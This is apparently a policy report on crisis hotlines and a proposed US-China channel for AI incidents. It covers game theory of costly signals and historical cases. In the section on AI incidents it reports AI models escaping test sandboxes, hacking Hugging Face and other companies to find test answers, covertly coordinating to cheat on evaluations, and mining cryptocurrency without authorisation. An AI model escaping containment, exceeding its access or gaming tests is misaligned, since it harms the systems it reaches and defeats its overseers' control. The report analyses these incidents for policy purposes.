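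The US Air Force had a scare of this kind in late 1961, on lines inside its own warning network. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962) describes how officers at the headquarters of the American nuclear bomber force saw a signal that something was wrong with the radar stations watching the Arctic for missiles. They tried to check with the air defence headquarters in Colorado, but the lines there were dead too. Duplicate circuits were supposed to make a simultaneous failure impossible. The officers had no intelligence that the Soviets were preparing a strike, but they couldn't rule one out, and their commander ordered bombers carrying hydrogen bombs to the runways.

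Communications came back after about four minutes, and the bombers did not take off. A design mistake apparently caused the outage, since all the back-up lines ran together at one point. The officers had found the outage more alarming because they trusted the back-ups, as Bayes' rule would predict.

In May 1967, three American warning radars appeared to be jammed, and commanders prepared more bombers for launch. According to CBS News, a small group of military forecasters convinced them that a solar storm was the cause. The commanders could stand down because they had evidence that did not depend on the radars or the Soviet Union's word.

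An attacker has an obvious reason to destroy a warning radar but less reason to cut a hotline, which it could use to lie.

### Why a reassuring answer may be disbelieved

The figures in the table depend on attackers usually staying silent. But an attacker who knew that an answer would reduce suspicion from 20% to 3% would have a strong reason to answer and call the missile an accident. If attackers answered as often as governments that had made a mistake, A would learn nothing from an answer or from silence, and its estimate would stay at 20%.

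*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon, makes a similar argument about threats. In its model, state A is deciding how much to take from state B and does not know whether B would fight. B can first announce whatever it likes without penalty, which scholars call cheap talk. If A took less after hearing a tough announcement, B would make one whether or not it meant to fight. A knows this, so it ignores the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

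A costly signal is an act that is believable because a bluffer would find it too expensive. Fearon gives five common examples:

- building weapons
- mobilising troops
- signing alliance treaties
- supporting troops in a foreign country
- creating political costs at home that a leader will pay if the statement proves false

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) divides costly signals into two kinds. A government can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilisation, or tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek) reports experiments on these two kinds and two others, and finds that all four can make a signal more credible when the costs are high.

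Fearon's examples are mostly ways for a government to show that it is willing to fight. A government explaining an accident has to show the opposite, and mobilising troops would make things worse. It needs to do something that would be a bigger sacrifice for an attacker than for a government that has made a mistake. Ordering nearby forces back to base might work, because an attacker would want them in place.

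An apology is weaker evidence because a government about to start a war can put up with the embarrassment of admitting a mistake. A public promise not to attack has a similar weakness, since the public may forgive a leader for breaking it if the attack succeeds.

### Why private talk sometimes works

Governments do draw conclusions from what their rivals tell them, so hotlines can be useful for explaining an incident. The political scientist Robert Trager studied British foreign policy documents from the 60 years between the Crimean War and the First World War. *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (Trager, 2016), a review of research on diplomacy, reports that about half of the inferences officials drew in those documents came from diplomatic encounters.

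*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) explains how private talk can be informative, beginning with an exchange in 1876. Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. It moved no troops, and its leaders made no public commitment that they would be ashamed to break. Russia nevertheless expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary from then on.

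In Trager's account, the Russians could believe the reply because Germany was risking its relationship with them by giving it, which a German government that cared little about Austria-Hungary would not have done. The reply cost nothing to send, and any cost would come from the Russian reaction. Trager illustrates the distinction with money. A signal that costs $100 to send is costly, but a free message that leads somebody else to take $100 from the sender is technically costless. The receiver may have good reason to believe either one.

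Reputation can also make private messages credible. Trager describes a model by the political scientist Anne Sartori in which governments are mostly honest because they want others to believe them in later disputes. This incentive helps an established channel, where a lie would make future calls less believable. It helps less against a surprise attack, because the attacker may not care whether anyone believes its next call.

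Privacy can make it easier for the receiver to give way. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) models two leaders who each answer to a domestic audience, and finds that a private threat can be as compelling as a public one even though it is less credible. A leader can give in to a private threat without losing face in public. The same probably applies to explanations, since a leader can accept one privately without immediately having to defend that decision at home.

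*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) tested some of these ideas on records of the Berlin crisis of 1958-63. It used machine learning to analyse more than 18,000 documents, including White House assessments of Soviet resolve. Soviet actions influenced those assessments most, followed by private statements and then public ones. The study covered one government's view of one rival, and it examined judgements about resolve rather than about whether an event was an accident. Still, it suggests that a hotline message can persuade more than a press conference but is unlikely to outweigh what the sender's forces are doing.

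### What a call gives away

A government that calls reveals something before the other side hears the message. In a later book, Trager says that even making a diplomatic approach conveys information. A minister who calls within minutes of an explosion evidently knows something about it, which may look like guilt. Repeated calls may make the minister seem afraid of war, and the other government may press its advantage.

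This seems to have happened to the Soviet Union in March 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought twice over Zhenbao, an island in a border river. On 21 March the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone the Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, on a direct line left over from the two countries' alliance. The Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him, according to the American research organisation CNA.

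A Soviet diplomat told the East German ambassador in Beijing that Kosygin was willing to speak to the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, instead (Hertzfeld, 1969, *Telegram to East German Foreign Ministry from Ambassador to China*). But on 22 March China's foreign ministry told the Soviet embassy that a direct telephone line was "no longer advantageous" and that Moscow should use diplomatic channels.

*Zhou Enlai's Report to Mao Zedong and Mao's Comments* (1969) records Zhou's reasoning. He reported that the Soviets had tried to call and that their troops were moving near the island. He thought the Soviets might seize it that day, but also that they were making "an empty gesture". It is unclear whether he meant the calls, the troop movements or both. He and his colleagues decided to strengthen their forces on the river bank and to end contact by telephone. Mao agreed and ordered immediate preparations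 for negotiations.

Beijing then gave no substantive reply to two Soviet proposals for border talks. CNA suggests several reasons, including a party congress in April, and thinks the Soviet offers probably strengthened Zhou's belief that Moscow was bluffing. If so, Kosygin's attempt to calm the crisis made the Soviet threat look less serious. The Soviet Union had also been broadcasting nuclear threats to China in Mandarin, so the Chinese had good reason to doubt that the calls were meant to reassure them.

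Beijing's view changed in August, after another bloody border clash and a press briefing by the director of the CIA. He revealed that Moscow had been asking other communist governments about an attack on China's nuclear programme. CNA argues that these private inquiries impressed Beijing much more than the broadcasts had. China began preparing for war at once. It later raised the alert level of its nuclear forces, and by October its leaders had left the capital, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

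A call is somewhat credible because the caller risks looking weak, which a government would not normally do without a reason. But this doesn't help the receiver tell an accident from an attack, because an attacker may also be willing to look weak for a few hours.

### When the channel is part of the quarrel

Ely Ratner complained in 2023, according to Fortune, that China closes and reopens channels to show its mood. If a government closes its channels whenever relations are bad, a caller who gets no answer learns that relations are bad, which the caller probably knew already, and learns little about the incident. In the example, such a habit could explain why B stays silent after 70% of accidents. An answer becomes ambiguous too, because the caller may take it as a sign that relations are improving.

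Closing a channel can still show determination. Schelling compared a dangerous confrontation to two climbers roped together near a cliff. As Trager explains, a climber who moves closer to the edge shows that he is willing to risk a fall that would take both of them down. A government that cancels safety talks also accepts a greater risk of collision for both sides. Cancelling them signals little if nobody expected the channel to work, but it is dangerous if the channel had been preventing accidents.

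The habit is hard to break because each government's behaviour justifies the other's. Trager notes that every model of cheap talk has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which nobody pays attention to messages and so nobody has a reason to send accurate ones. If Washington expects Beijing to use the channel only to show its mood, Washington will pay little attention to its messages, and Beijing will have little reason to send a careful explanation. One prompt, honest answer would probably not change this, because Washington could dismiss it as another sign of Beijing's mood.

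### False reassurance and how to check it

A government planning an attack can use a channel to gain time. The French diplomat François de Callières advised in 1716 that a threat should come just before the attack, so that the victim would have no time to find allies. Trager points out that anyone following this advice would have to mislead the victim until then. Fearon adds that states may hide their willingness to fight to help a first strike succeed or to avoid looking like the aggressor.

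An attacker can often hide its plans without lying. In Trager's model, a determined state sometimes makes no demand because doing so would probably lead the other side to prepare for war. Sometimes the other side would have given in if it had known, and the two states fight a war that one message could have prevented. The model partly supports the assumption that attackers usually stay silent, but it doesn't justify a figure as high as 90%.

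Michael O'Hanlon, an American defence expert whom Miller quotes, warns that hotlines "can just be vehicles for propaganda and deception". Miller treats this as a possibility and gives no confirmed case of a government lying over a hotline to cover an attack. The nearest case is the Russian officers' denial in Syria in 2018, which may have been an honest mistake. Such deception may be rare, but there have been few opportunities for it because few governments with hotlines have gone to war with each other.

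The receiver's best protection is to check the message, which it can do if the message contains a claim it can test with its own radar, satellites or investigators before it has to act. "It was an accident" is hard to test because it is about intentions. Johnson's 1967 message that aircraft were going to help the damaged Liberty was easier to test, because anyone tracking the aircraft could see where they went. The claim should also be hard for an attacker to make true, since an attacker could send a few aircraft to a damaged ship as cover for something else.

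A can learn from B's message without trusting B if A can check what it says. Suppose B now calls after every incident but always lies about its attacks. Its message includes a claim that turns out to be true after 95% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. In 1,000 incidents, 200 of them attacks, A would confirm the claim after 760 accidents and 20 attacks. Confirming the claim would therefore lower the probability of an attack from 20% to less than 3%.

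A message that fails a check can do harm even if the sender believed it. On 10 June 1967 Kosygin told Johnson that his information about Israel ending its military action in Syria "is not borne out". Miller observes that Johnson sometimes appeared either uninformed or dishonest, and Kosygin could not easily tell which. Johnson was describing the actions of an army he did not control. A government is less likely to be wrong about its own forces.

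Those claims are also the ones governments least like to make. Fearon notes that a state conceals its capabilities when revealing them would leave it militarily vulnerable. India could have told Pakistan in 2022 where its stray missile came from and what other launches, if any, to expect, and Pakistan could have checked at least part of that. But the more India said about how the missile had been launched, the more Pakistan would have learned about the weapons India still had ready to fire.

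## How does an AI incident differ from a military one?

In most of the military cases, both governments knew within hours that something had happened, because there was a wreck, a captured crew or a ship in the wrong place. The difficulty was getting the other side to talk about it. An AI incident may leave nothing for the other government to see, in which case the government that knows about it has to volunteer the news. A channel for AI incidents is therefore more likely to fail because a government doesn't report an incident than because the other government doesn't respond.

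Some of the motives that kept leaders from using crisis channels would matter less in an AI incident, since there is usually no crew to detain and no patrol to deter. A lack of facts, a lack of permission and fear of blame would matter more, though how much more depends on the kind of incident.

### Four types of incident

The AI incident most like past military collisions is an autonomous weapon malfunctioning near the other side's forces. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagined an American machine losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wanting to tell the Chinese that whatever the machine was doing was unintended. Both militaries would probably see the machine at about the same time, but only its owner could know that it had a fault, and even the owner might be guessing if the radio link had failed. No such case between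 American and Chinese forces is publicly known, though the 2023 balloon comes close if one accepts Beijing's account that it was a stray civilian craft.

A frontier model, one of the most capable that exist, could escape its developer's control, as some of OpenAI's models did in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, writes that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

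Other developers have had similar trouble. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, report that models from Anthropic got out of internal tests and hacked companies. In March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without authorisation and was trying to mine cryptocurrency on its own initiative, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026).

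Somebody could also steal a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training. A thief with enough computers could then run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer would find out later, if at all. No theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known, but there have been less serious incidents. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports on an alleged attempt to make recordings at OpenAI.

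A rival can also train another model on a model's answers, which copies part of its ability but not its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with its model Claude between May and July to such a campaign by Alibaba.

The last type is a cyberattack carried out by an AI agent, a system that performs a long task by itself, when nobody can say who is behind it. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, which used the company's own coding tool. Fortune (2025) reported that the campaign had about 30 targets around the world, and that Anthropic had "high confidence" the operators were a Chinese state-sponsored group. Because the model was American and the operators, by this account, were Chinese, a victim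 looking only at its own network might have blamed either country.

| Incident | Who knows first | Who is harmed | What the other government can see | What a warning would reveal | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon malfunctions | Both militaries see it, but only the owner may know it is a fault | Nearby crews | The machine and what it does | The fault, and perhaps how the weapon works | Hypothetical |
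| Frontier model escapes | The developer or the first victim | Anyone whose systems it reaches | Nothing, unless there is a victim in its country | An unreleased capability and poor containment | Has happened, with limited harm |
| Weights stolen | The thief, then perhaps the developer | The developer, then the thief's targets | Nothing, unless its own agents did it | Poor security, and that a copy is loose | Hypothetical, with milder forms |
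| AI agent attacks, owner unclear | The company whose model the attacker uses, or a victim | The targets | Damage to its own networks | What the sender knows about the attacker, and how | Has happened |

### Nobody else may notice

Pakistan had the wreckage of India's missile, but if the Alibaba developers had kept quiet about their model, Washington would probably never have heard of it. A government that says nothing about such an incident runs little risk of discovery at first. The risk grows once there are victims abroad, but a message sent then will sound like a confession. A warning would earn the most goodwill before the other side has found any damage, which is also when silence seems safest.

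It will also be hard to tell whether an AI incident channel is working. Austin knew that Wei had refused his call about the balloon, but if Beijing hears nothing from Washington for two years, it will be hard for Beijing to know whether there were no incidents worth reporting or Washington didn't report them.

### What companies know before governments

After the EP-3 collision, the people who knew most served in the two countries' armed forces and had superiors to report to. An engineer who discovers that a model has got out works for a company, and the company largely decides whom to tell.

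An AI company may be slow to find out about an incident involving its own models. OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, nearly two months before the main attack, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In the spring, a group of its models set up a secret message board to swap ideas on how to cheat in tests, and staff did not notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a system that the company did not monitor by default.

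American law did not oblige OpenAI to tell anyone. According to Booth, California and New York require large AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it could kill or badly injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says the version the legislature passed would have covered this incident, but that companies lobbied successfully to weaken it. Bessent said in an interview on "The Axios Show" that federal reviews of new models are voluntary (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The FBI declined to comment two days after OpenAI's announcement (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*), so it is hard to say how much the government knew.

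An American official staffing an AI incident channel would probably have had nothing to send in June. He could have told Beijing in good faith, but wrongly, that there was no incident.

The Chinese government supervises its AI companies more closely, but it seems to have been similarly surprised. In a misuse report published on 10 September 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had been feeding their own users' conversations into Claude, and that some of the material was sensitive and came from "state-affiliated actors". China's internet regulator is now investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, writes that Anthropic's report set off the inquiry. If so, an American company knew about a leak of Chinese data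 before the Chinese regulator did.

A useful warning about an AI incident would have to travel from a company to its own government, then to the rival government, and then to whichever bank or network operator can act on it. Past hotlines mostly had to connect the two governments. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the research group IAPS, acknowledge that neither country has good incident reporting at home. They would start building a channel anyway, because better reporting may take too long to develop. That seems reasonable, but until reporting improves, the channel will carry only what companies choose to tell their governments.

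### Malfunction and attack look alike

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not know which model the "attacker" had used, and it had reported the matter to law enforcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently among the earliest known cyberattacks run by an AI agent. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during a test. The public had therefore had a detailed description of the attack for five days before learning who was responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese port and the evidence had pointed to an American model, Beijing might well have spent those days preparing a response.

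An explanation is also harder to believe than in the earlier missile example, because cyber intrusions are nearly always deliberate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 950 of 1,000 serious intrusions are attacks and 50 are accidents. As before, the other government calls with an explanation after 90% of accidents, and falsely claims that 10% of attacks were accidents. The victim then hears 45 true explanations and 95 false ones.

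| | Stray missile | Cyber intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of attack before any call | 20% | 95% |
| True explanations in 1,000 incidents | 720 | 45 |
| False explanations in 1,000 incidents | 20 | 95 |
| Probability of attack after an explanation | 3% | 68% |

The way states answer questions almost settled whether the missile was an attack or an accident, but in an AI incident the same kind of answers would leave an attack about twice as likely as an accident. If AI systems escape control more often, a state's claim that one escaped will become easier to believe.

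OpenAI's account was more believable than most because it fitted what the models had taken, test answers that would be of little use to a spy. Matching log files would have been weaker evidence. They can show whose model it was but not whether its owner intended an attack, because a deliberate attacker would have the same logs.

Sophistication used to be one of investigators' better clues when the owner was unclear, because they could argue that only a state had the people and tools for a complicated operation. Anthropic now considers it an unreliable sign of who is responsible, having seen a lone hacktivist, criminals and a state espionage operator each sustain campaigns that would recently have needed many skilled people. Karson and Koh would keep clearly adversarial incidents that investigators have traced to a state out of the channel. This is sensible after an attack has been traced,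 but a warning is most useful earlier, when the caller may not know whether the attack came from criminals or from the state he is calling.

### Harm can outrun permission to speak

The EP-3 stayed where it was while diplomats argued about it, and the 12-hour wait for the first meeting did not make the collision any worse. An AI incident can keep spreading while officials seek permission to discuss it. Anthropic describes a criminal group that went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The DTL procedure allows 48 hours for a reply, about sixteen times as long.

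Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in its attacker's log. If the attack filled the whole weekend, that is about six a minute.

Developers cannot always stop an AI agent quickly. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a closed training environment. In 2.5 hours, a request to talk to a Chinese official might not get past the first of the four approvals it needs.

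An autonomous weapon may leave no time for a call before it fires. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) warned that a weapon on high alert could mistake a routine incident for an attack and respond automatically. It noted that some shipboard defences, unlike nuclear command systems, can fire without a human decision. If one of them shoots at a stray drone, the two states will be able to talk only after the shooting.

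Some AI incidents move more slowly. OpenAI's agents were probing Hugging Face in May, and a warning in June would have been early enough to prevent the July attack. The delay was in noticing the problem, so a faster link between governments would not have shortened it.

### What a warning gives away

Besides the cause of the attack, competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement that the company had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its most advanced at the time, that its isolated test environment could leak, and that its models could find software flaws nobody knew about. A week later, OpenAI added that the stronger model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. A company that sells such models may not mind revealing their capabilities, but a government that told a military rival the same things would be giving away intelligence about a possible weapon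 and how poorly its developer had contained it.

Some of the most useful details are also the most dangerous to share. To protect its networks, the receiving government needs to know which flaw the model exploited. OpenAI disclosed the flaw to the software's maker so that the maker could fix it. An intelligence service that got the same description before the fix could use it against everyone who ran the software. The sender therefore has a reason to wait for the fix, which leaves the receiver exposed until then.

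The theft of an AI model's weights is probably the hardest incident to warn a rival about. The rival government may be the leading suspect, and a call would reveal that the victim had noticed the theft. If criminals stole the weights, the rival would learn from the call that a copy was circulating and might try to obtain one.

Warnings about theft would also go mostly in one direction. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so nobody needs to steal those. In the same interview, as Brown reports, Bessent complained that anyone in the world can import Chinese models that are 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and have no guardrails. Washington might want a warning before such a model is released more than a warning about a theft, but Beijing may not see the release as an incident.

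### Where the old reasons for silence weaken

Beijing's main strategic argument for an unreliable channel hardly applies to most AI incidents. Hu's comparison to seat belts for speeders assumes that American patrols are operating off China's coast. A test that goes wrong in an American data centre doesn't challenge anyone's territory. Chinese models have escaped too, so both countries are creating the risk and both would benefit from a reliable channel.

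Some moral hazard remains, since a developer might take more risks if it expected its government to smooth over an escape. But developers are unlikely to become more careful because the other government doesn't answer calls. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks slowing down would help China catch up, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), and a few unanswered calls to Beijing would hardly change his position.

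Delay also brings less leverage in an AI incident, because there is no crew whose families are waiting. A government that knew how to stop a spreading model could still ask for something in return for its help, so bargaining power may pass to whoever has the technical knowledge. Public anger at home has been a minor problem so far because known AI incidents have done limited damage, but it would become a serious one if a foreign model shut down a hospital and patients died.

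Many of the dangers threaten both countries. Before the September summit, Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed uncontrolled agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks. Officials often speak of common threats before a summit, so this is not strong evidence by itself. The economic argument is more convincing. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites two scholars who expect that a cyberattack shutting down much of Chinese manufacturing would have global effects like those of the COVID pandemic. If they are right, Washington has a selfish reason to prevent such an attack.

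The easiest warning to send may be one about a third country's model. In a second scenario, Ruhl imagined China learning that such a model was accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Neither China nor the United States would have a fault to admit, though China might have to hide how it had found out.

Resolving an AI incident also takes engineers more than generals. Staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out together what had happened in July, and they needed log files more than an agreed position on blame. Hugging Face did its own analysis with GLM-5.2, an openly published Chinese model, because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data. Engineers can often settle the matter they are discussing, as the air operations officers in Syria could. For similar reasons, MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments' technical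 experts to talk to each other. A Chinese government engineer may still need approval before answering an American one, but he faces fewer political obstacles than a general discussing a collision.

Little of this helps with an autonomous weapon. An American drone that strays in the South China Sea may well be patrolling near a coast that Beijing already wants American patrols to leave. Chinese officers could hold the drone, as they held the underwater one in 2016, and the Pentagon would call the same ministry that declined to talk about the balloon.

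## What have the United States and China agreed about AI incidents?

Each government has published one sentence about the channel they agreed to set up in September 2026. Most other public information comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the talks for Washington, and from an earlier attempt at an AI dialogue that did not last.

### The Geneva dialogue

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired them with one official from the State Department and another from the National Security Council. Geopolitechs, a website on technology policy, described the result as very limited consensus and no agreement. Its article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China seemed to treat the talks partly as a way to steady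 the wider relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while the Americans treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

That August, a Chinese statement after a meeting between senior officials indicated there would be a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, written before the 2026 talks began, calls this the only concrete understanding the two countries had reached on AI.

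The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the Americans had staffed it. The State Department position that supported the dialogue also disappeared. A channel can evidently lapse without either government deciding to close it.

### From Beijing to Washington

Interest revived in the spring of 2026 with alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. Trump visited Beijing in May, and a few days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. In his remarks, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo discussed developing and governing AI but did not mention emergencies.

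Some people in both countries saw the talks as a move in the AI race. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued the talks would give Washington useful insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This benefit to the Americans is also a good reason for the Chinese to say little. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI on the summit agenda because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage.

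The talks took place in the United States the weekend before Xi's September visit. Laurie Chen (2026) reports in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that they were the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats.

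Trade negotiators led this dialogue, whereas diplomats had led the Geneva talks. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held it under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

### Two versions of one sentence

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) still said that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late that night. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on 26 September. It lists AI seventh of the eight items.

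*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements together:

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

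The rest of the wording is so similar that the negotiators probably worked from a common text. In both versions the governments have only agreed to establish the channel, so neither government announced that it had opened.

The two names probably reflect Trump's taste more than a disagreement about scope. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", but Beijing's statement uses "AI". A second White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September replacing the old term with the new one. Researchers have generally used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. By that definition, the channel would not cover any of the incidents described so far, including the break-out of OpenAI's models in July. Neither government is likely to intend this, but either could use the ambiguity to avoid reporting an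 incident.

They disagree more seriously about what the dialogue might lead to. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Guo said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, though China was willing to keep talking to the Americans. The incident channel can work without settling this disagreement, because a government can send a warning without accepting anyone's rules. That may also be why Trump could agree to the channel while saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

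Guo justified continuing the dialogue by calling it "integral to the vision of a constructive China-U.S. relationship", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Geopolitechs saw a similar attitude in China's approach to the Geneva talks. If Beijing values the talks as a sign of good relations, it has a reason to stop them when relations are bad, as it did with the military talks in 2022.

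### Bessent's account and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest official description of the plan so far. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. The Chinese statement in September had mentioned neither subject.

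Bessent also said that the channel would let either government swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving "its SI models", according to EconoTimes' paraphrase in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Read literally, this means each government would report only on models from its own country and not warn the other about a third country's model, although Bessent may not have meant to set that limit.

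Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The tone was warm, despite new American restrictions that week on China's access to advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the results of their earlier meetings.

The AI news from Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A ship's defences that automatically shoot down a stray drone would break the first rule, but perhaps not the second. Either rule would go beyond the Lima statement,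 which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither would require a government to tell the other when a weapon malfunctions.

It is unclear whether the November exchange on AI took place. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, and by early December there was no public report of the exchange or any outcome. They may have met privately, or they may be counting the Shenzhen meeting, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, as the exchange. But the Chinese commerce ministry had publicised the September talks within days, and it announced that the Board of Trade, a new body for negotiating tariff cuts, had met by video on 13 November. The simplest explanation is that the AI exchange has been delayed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

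### The military memorandum

The Chinese statement of September ends with a separate agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on "crisis communication and prevention" and to do so "as soon as possible". The memorandum may result from what Hegseth and Dong agreed in Malaysia ten months earlier.

A working group on the same subject held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), the Chinese defence ministry said the group had discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. If this is the group that the two militaries set up in 2020, it has met less than once a year.

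By early December there was no public report that anyone had signed the memorandum. Unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post that in mid-November the negotiators were trying to finish before the Shenzhen summit, but that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing them down. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Tserkovny, 2026), a Russian news item, relayed their account. If the sources are right, Washington is causing the delay this time.

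The memorandum matters for AI because nobody has said which channel the governments would use if an autonomous weapon went astray. The trade officials who negotiated the AI channel cannot recall a drone. A second channel could be a useful backup, but only if both governments know which one to try first. Otherwise the Pentagon might call the Chinese defence ministry while Beijing was waiting to hear from the Treasury.

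### What neither government has published

EconoTimes notes that the public statements leave out who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify and what should happen after an alert. They also leave out how quickly the receiver must reply and whether the channel would stay open if other contacts stopped.

| Question | What officials have said | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|
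| Which incidents trigger a warning? | "Serious" ones; the American proposal was for threats to national security | Any definition, and whether near misses, thefts or another country's models count |
| Who staffs the channel? | Bessent led the talks for Washington | The offices, their hours and what the staff may say without asking |
| How fast is a reply due? | Warnings should be swift | Any deadline for a receipt or an answer |
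| What happens after an alert? | Nothing | Whether the receiver must investigate, share data or hold back from retaliating |
| Does the channel survive a suspension? | Nothing | Whether it depends on the AI dialogue or the trade talks |

The first gap would cause trouble quickly. In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, as EconoTimes also reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, an American official could reasonably have decided that the event did not threaten national security and was not worth a warning. Chinese officials who found an American model inside a government system would probably have disagreed.

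On speed, Bessent's promise covers only the sender, and nothing published rules out a 48-hour clause like the DTL's.

Whether the AI talks would be suspended is harder to judge, because they began inside the trade talks. This might protect them, because both governments want lower tariffs, whereas mainly Washington wanted the military meetings. But the AI talks could easily stop if the trade talks broke down, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Taiwan could also cause another break. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) points out that the September summit left that dispute unresolved.

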